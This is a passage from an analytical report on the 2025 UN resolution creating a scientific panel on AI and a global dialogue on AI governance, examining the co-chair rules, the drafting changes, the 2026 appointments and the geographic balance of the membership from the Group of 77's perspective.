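The elements paper has no rule about chairs. The zero draft introduces one for both bodies, pairing a chair from a developed country with one from a developing country. The Secretary-General was to appoint the pair for the Expert Committee, and the President of the General Assembly was to appoint a pair for each yearly Dialogue. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) mentions the Dialogue's co-chairs and their tasks, but not the requirement that one come from a developed country and the other from a developing country.

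The President of the Assembly still makes the appointments for the Dialogue. Rev2 changed the process for the Panel, whose members now elect two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs from among themselves. These officers are the closest thing the Panel has to the bureau the Group asked for, although experts rather than governments elect them.

The resolution gives the Panel's co-chairs one specific task, which is to meet the General Assembly up to twice a year to report on the Panel's work and hear governments' views. Rev2 had provided for one such meeting a year. The resolution does not require the Panel to act on those views, and it does not mention a veto or casting vote for the co-chairs over the Panel's report.

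The Dialogue's co-chairs choose its main topics and write a summary of each meeting. Because they write the summary together, each can probably keep out a sentence that their side would find unacceptable. The first pair, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, were already leading consultations in January 2026, when the Group of 77 thanked them. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, must also hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI, which will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact.

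The pairing rule may not have come from the Group, which wanted fair representation "at all levels" but did not ask for paired chairs in its public statements of January, February and March. The UN often appoints one diplomat from a developed country and one from a developing country to run a negotiation, and Spain and Costa Rica ran these talks. The co-facilitators may have copied this arrangement into the rule. The rule also gives developed and developing countries equal numbers of chairs, although the two categories differ greatly in size and the resolution does not define either of them.

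### The Dialogue's format and venues

In its opening statement on 17 January, the Group of 77 had asked for a Dialogue with "a strong intergovernmental foundation" in its format, location and participation. The resolution provides for a single plenary meeting of governments and other participants, with no separate tracks, lasting at most two days. The meeting includes a high-level segment for governments, a presentation of the Panel's report and discussions by theme.

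The zero draft called the Dialogue an "intergovernmental and multi-stakeholder platform", which left some room for the Group's two tracks. ICC warned that this could suggest separate discussions and wanted the Compact's phrase about "governments and all relevant stakeholders" instead. By Rev2, the text used almost exactly those words. It is impossible to tell whether business lobbying contributed to the change, because European governments also wanted an open format.

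The Dialogue takes place alongside existing UN meetings. In February the Group of 77 had supported "aligning with key UN meetings", and in March it strongly rejected combining the Dialogue with other forums. A separate event in the same week is closer to aligning than to combining, so the outcome is nearer to the Group's position than it may appear, although the Dialogue will have to compete with the other meetings for attention.

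The Group wanted a yearly Dialogue held in one place. Under the zero draft, it would have begun in New York in September 2025, moved to Geneva in 2026, and then gone to whichever countries offered to host it. From Rev3 onwards, it alternates between Geneva and New York. The first meeting was to be held in Geneva in 2026, alongside the AI for Good summit of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency. The second was to be in New York in 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology. The Dialogue still rotates, but between two cities where most developing countries already have diplomats, which meets much of the Group's practical concern.

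The planned outcome of the Dialogue changed in almost every draft. Under Rev1, whenever the Dialogue met in New York, the co-chairs would prepare a declaration for the General Assembly to adopt. Rev2 reduced this to a chapter on AI in the review of the Compact. Rev3 proposed a separate resolution on AI governance, and Rev4 proposed a declaration that governments would negotiate and companies and campaigners could endorse. The final text includes the 2027 consultations but doesn't name a document to come out of them. The United States objected even to this, telling the Assembly that such an agreement was unnecessary and would get in the way of "open and frank discussions".

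### Matching a demand and causing a change

Several changes match what the Group had asked for. After the Group refused to support Rev2, Rev3 included much more on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. Rev2's list of topics for the Dialogue had only the words "capacity gaps". Rev3 added access to AI applications and training in high-performance computing, along with a new paragraph directing UN agencies towards this work. Global Partners Digital had reported a week earlier that the Group wanted exactly this kind of support, so these additions are the best circumstantial evidence of the Group's influence. The return of states' nominations after Rev4 is also good circumstantial evidence.

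Neither is proof, because the co-facilitators did not attribute their edits to anyone and other governments could have wanted the same things. The case is weaker still for geographic balance, because Britain and the Nordic countries also supported the principle. The Group did not request a nationality limit in its public statements from the start of the talks.

Iran, a member of the Group, told the Assembly that four priorities from a letter the Group had sent had been "largely disregarded": a plenary through which governments would engage with the Panel, a central role for states in nominations, a negotiated outcome from the Dialogue every two years, and fellowships for developing countries. This is clearly true of the plenary and the fellowships, but a little harsh on nominations, given the clause restored in August. The 2027 consultations are also at least a weak form of negotiated outcome.

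The resolution's funding provisions are also weak. It encourages donors to pay for travel by participants from developing countries. The UN Secretariat put the identifiable costs of the new bodies at $60,000 to $100,000 a year from 2026, but this excluded travel, which it assumed voluntary contributions would cover, and the cost of meetings whose format was still undecided.

The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, but Argentina, another member of the Group, dissociated itself from the whole text because it had already rejected the agreement that contained the Compact. The United States dissociated itself from the references to gender and to the UN's development goals. The EU said it was not entirely satisfied and that the process had been "tougher than expected".

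The Group as a whole responded more warmly than Iran. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77, said that the bloc was "pleased to join consensus" and called the text a "balanced and forward-looking foundation" for cooperation. It added that the Group's "considerable flexibility" in the talks "should not be misconstrued as a willingness to compromise on our core priorities". It put capacity-building first among these, followed by a meaningful part in nominations, a clear outcome for the Dialogue, and the continuation of both bodies under a strong intergovernmental framework. The resolution does not guarantee that the bodies will continue, and governments may decide the question when they review the Compact.

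## Who was appointed in 2026 and how balanced the result is

### The open call and the review

Guterres opened the call for candidates on 25 September 2025, a month after the Assembly adopted the rules, and closed it on 31 October. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* took its selection criteria from the resolution and required candidates to apply in English. Governments could nominate people, but their nominees had to submit the same online form and CV as everyone else.

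More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 places. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the applications. Guterres called this an "independent review" in *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. It was independent of governments, but the same three UN bodies also supply staff for the Panel's secretariat. Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy, coordinates the secretariat with the digital office. According to Oweke, governments had wanted a wider range of UN agencies to support the Panel, rather than leaving this to that office.

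It is difficult to tell how much governments' nominations counted. The United Nations' *FAQ* repeats the resolution's promise of "due consideration" but doesn't say how many candidates, or how many of the final 40, were nominated by governments. At least one member apparently was, because the UN's summary of the February debate calls the Russian member Russia's nominee. Without a figure, the Group cannot know whether it got the "meaningful participation" in nominations it had asked for. The American complaint about a "non-transparent" process also has some merit. The criteria were clearer than in 2023, but Guterres did not explain in his public statements how the reviewers narrowed 2,600 names to 40.

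### The vote of 12 February

Guterres sent his list to the Assembly on 4 February 2026 as document A/80/619. Eight days later the United States asked for a recorded vote, and the Assembly appointed all 40 people by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Paraguay and Tunisia belong to the Group. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records no explanation from either.

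Ukraine said it supported the Panel but abstained because the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, had links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not object to one person without withholding its support from all 40. Other governments that wanted more say over the membership would have had the same problem.

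Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77, supported the list and regretted that anyone had called a vote. It said that selection should be transparent, inclusive and based on merit, and recognised the Secretary-General's "efforts to ensure broad geographical representation", but it did not call the result balanced. It also did not mention governments' nominations, which the Group had named as a priority six months earlier. Mexico, a former member of the Group, went further and praised the list's "solid balance".

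The other 72 UN members did not vote. Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion*, by a former employee of the International Atomic Energy Agency, notes that small island states and smaller African countries were absent far more often than rich ones, and suggests that absence often signals "quiet dissatisfaction". That probably reads too much into it, since small missions cannot cover every meeting and a country that falls two years behind on its UN dues loses its vote. Some governments may also have preferred not to annoy Washington.

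The absences affect how much backing the Group can claim for the list. Only 58 countries outside the Group could have voted in favour, so at least 59 of its members must have. But if nearly all the rich countries voted, as the Envoy commentary suggests, only about half of the Group's 133 UN members supported the list, which their chair had endorsed.

### Members by nationality and region

The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists one nationality for each of the 40 experts, and these match the nationalities that IISD reported from the Secretary-General's proposal. The experts have 37 nationalities in all, rather than the 33 that Ressa mentioned to the Assembly in June. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, the most the rules allow.

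Nineteen members, or 48 per cent, come from Group countries:

- **Africa:** Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda, with one each;
- **Asia-Pacific:** two from China, and one each from India, Iran, Pakistan, the Philippines, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates;
- **Latin America and the Caribbean:** Brazil, Chile, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, with one each.

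Without China, the Group has 17 seats, or 43 per cent. If its seats matched its 69 per cent share of UN membership, it would have 27 or 28. The table compares the regional groups' seats with their shares of UN membership and of the world population.

| Regional group | Share of UN members | Approximate share of world population | Panel members | Share of the Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 28% | 19% | 8 | 20% |
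| Asia-Pacific | 28% | 58% | 10 | 25% |
| Eastern Europe | 12% | 4% | 3 | 8% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 17% | 8% | 4 | 10% |
| Western Europe and others | 15% | 12% | 15 | 38% |

The Western Europe and others group is the only one with more seats than either its number of countries or its population would give it. It holds 38 per cent of the seats, almost the same share as it had on the Advisory Body. Its 15 members include one each from Türkiye and Israel, which belong to this group for UN elections. Africa has about three seats fewer than its number of countries would give it, but slightly more than its population would.

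Asia-Pacific falls short on both measures, and far short on population. This is partly because each nationality is limited to two members, so India and China, which together have over a third of the world's people, can hold at most four of the 40 seats. India has only one. None of the region's ten members is from Central Asia or the Pacific islands.

The resolution asked for candidates from "varying levels of technological development", and the Panel is less balanced in this respect than its African total suggests. Four members, a tenth of the Panel, come from the UN's list of least developed countries (Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Senegal and Uganda), though such countries make up nearly a quarter of the UN's members. Of the four, only Joyce Nakatumba Nabende, who heads an AI centre at Makerere University in Uganda, has her main post in her own country. The others work at the University of Luxembourg,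 at Princeton, and for Microsoft in Kenya.

### Nearly half, or less than a third

Assessments of the 40 members' geographic balance differ widely. Diplomats and experts met in New York the day after Guterres announced his list. *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), the UN Foundation's summary of that meeting, reports that "nearly half" of the members came from developing regions and that participants saw this as a good sign. According to the Envoy commentary, more than two thirds of the members "originate from the Global North or hold dual nationality linking them to it".

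The UN Foundation's figure is close to the 19 members from Group countries, or 20 if Mexico counts as developing. The Envoy figure is harder to check because the UN lists only one nationality per person. Twenty-one members come from outside the Group, so at least six of the Group's 19 would need a second nationality from a Northern country for the claim to be true. That is possible, but the commentary does not name them.

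Place of work gives almost the same answer and is easier to check. Six of the Group's 19 have their main posts at universities in Europe or North America:

- Tegawendé Bissyandé of Burkina Faso, at the University of Luxembourg;
- Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal, at Princeton;
- Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt, at ETH Zürich;
- Hoda Heidari of Iran, at Carnegie Mellon;
- Rita Orji of Nigeria, at Dalhousie University in Canada;
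- Alvitta Ottley of Saint Kitts and Nevis, at Washington University in St. Louis.

Adding these six to the 21 from outside the Group gives 27 of 40, or 68 per cent, which is just over two thirds.

| Who counts as coming from a developing country | Members | Share of the Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone from the African, Asia-Pacific or Latin American and Caribbean groups | 22 | 55% |
| Nationals of Group countries and Mexico | 20 | 50% |
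| Nationals of Group countries | 19 | 48% |
| The same, without China | 17 | 43% |
| Nationals of Group countries, without the six people listed above | 13 | 33% |
| The same, also without the member who works for Microsoft | 12 | 30% |

The last row uses roughly the same test by which the Group had 13 of the Advisory Body's 38 members. The Group's representation therefore rose slightly by nationality between 2023 and 2026 but fell slightly by employer.

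The Envoy commentary argues that the UN has included people who move between countries while leaving out their home countries' universities and laboratories. This is a reasonable criticism of the Panel as a way to build research in poorer countries, but a weaker criticism of the people appointed. Bissyandé co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. Ressa co-founded the news site Rappler in the Philippines and is also a professor at Columbia University in New York. She told the Assembly that many members are "hybrid", living in one country and moving between others. A rule excluding such people would penalise researchers for leaving places that could not fund their work.

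Only two members are listed as American, but about a dozen have a post at an American university or company. The panel, which the Trump administration voted against, has more links to American institutions than to those of any other country.

Four of those members work for large American technology firms. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Ethiopia leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya, Joëlle Barral of France leads research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Germany is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese of Italy is chief scientist at Salesforce. None of them is American, so they do not count toward the nationality limit for the United States. Each company has one member, which is within the limit of two per affiliation.

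Oweke doubts that the Panel can stay free of industry influence with these four on it, and notes that some of the companies face accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. This is awkward for the Group, since Tadesse counts towards its total but works for one of the companies it worries about depending on. The concern goes beyond American firms, as Neznamov works for Sberbank and Jian Wang, one of the two Chinese members, founded Alibaba's cloud business.

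### The chairs

At its first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the Panel elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines as co-chairs. As required, one is from a developed country and the other from a developing country. The resolution also allows up to three vice-chairs, but the UN's list of members does not show any.

On 31 October 2025, the President of the General Assembly announced the first co-chairs of the Global Dialogue, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia (United Nations, *Letter from the President of the General Assembly on Appointment of Co-Chairs*, 2025). On 16 October 2026, the President appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea to chair the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027 (United Nations, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*).

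All three chairs from developing countries come from members of the Group. None of the six chairs is African, although Africa is the largest of the Group's three regions. The categories are also loose, since South Korea is counted as developed but was a founding member of the Group and left in the 1990s.

The Geneva Dialogue gave developing countries more prominent roles. After receiving 366 expressions of interest, López and Tammsaar named a minister and a non-government expert to lead each of its four themes, in a letter published by the United Nations (2026). Three of the ministers came from Group countries (Gabon, Trinidad and Tobago, and Costa Rica) and the fourth came from Spain. The minister from Trinidad and Tobago co-led the theme of most concern to the Group, the divide between countries with and without AI capacity.

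### Whether the membership has affected the work

The Panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and presented it in Geneva five days later. Its first full report is due in 2027. Much of the preliminary report deals with the Group's concerns. The Panel found that in 2025 the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15 per cent, and the rest of the world had 10 per cent (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). It also found that AI development covers a small fraction of the world's 7,000 or more languages, although over 1,000 now have the data and other foundations needed for it. The Panel warned that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services may gain access to AI but lose practical control over its standards and safeguards.

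The Group has made that last argument itself, but so have many researchers in rich countries, and a less diverse panel could have reached the same findings. The sources are slightly better evidence of the members' influence. They include a 2026 study of an AI system that supports primary care clinicians, with Bilal Mateen, the Pakistani member, as first author, and a paper on a chatbot for community health workers in Rwanda. A panel without members who work on health in poorer countries could easily have missed both.

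The list of sources also includes a magazine article about the diagnostic accuracy of an AI health assistant from SberHealth, part of the same business group as Neznamov's employer. The report does not show who suggested which source, so this is not evidence of anything improper, but a published account of how members handle conflicts of interest would help in cases like this.

Wherever they came from, the members could do little about the lack of research on jobs. In June, Bangladesh asked the co-chairs about automation in the garment industry, freelancing and outsourcing. To show that AI's effects differ between countries, the report compares a fall in employment among young American workers with almost no effect in Denmark. The members acknowledge that economic studies are biased towards advanced economies, large firms and formal work.

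The report also repeats a claim from the UN's trade and development agency that 118 countries "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions". The Advisory Body originally found only that 118 countries had joined none of seven particular initiatives outside the UN. The claim also went out of date within a week, when delegations from 163 countries attended the Geneva Dialogue. These must have included more than 80 of the 118.

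The Group got only partial answers to the questions it put to the co-chairs in June. It had asked about recommendations, new ways to finance AI in developing countries, technology transfer, and intellectual property barriers. According to the UN transcript, neither co-chair discussed financing or technology transfer at the meeting, although the Assembly's President had said they could reply in writing.

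The report's section on the AI divide goes a little further. It says joint doctoral programmes, cheaper access to models and Guterres's proposed Global Fund on AI "may help". It mentions intellectual property only in calling for legal clarity about copyrighted training data. Ressa also told the Assembly which subjects the members had discussed for shorter briefs, including the environment, child safety and financial markets. Capacity-building, the Group's first priority, was not yet on her list, although one of the Panel's seven working groups covers it.

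The Geneva Dialogue, on 6 and 7 July, drew more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence" that López and Tammsaar identified. They wrote that countries need to build "capacity, not access alone", which closely follows the Panel's finding that the AI divide is about more than access. The Panel may have influenced the Dialogue here, though developing countries had been asking for capacity-building long before the Panel existed.

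In January the Group of 77 asked for financing, capacity-building and technology transfer, "in particular from developed to developing countries". The four points in the co-chairs' summary call for sustained investment and "access to relevant technologies and resources", but do not specify who should provide or pay for them.
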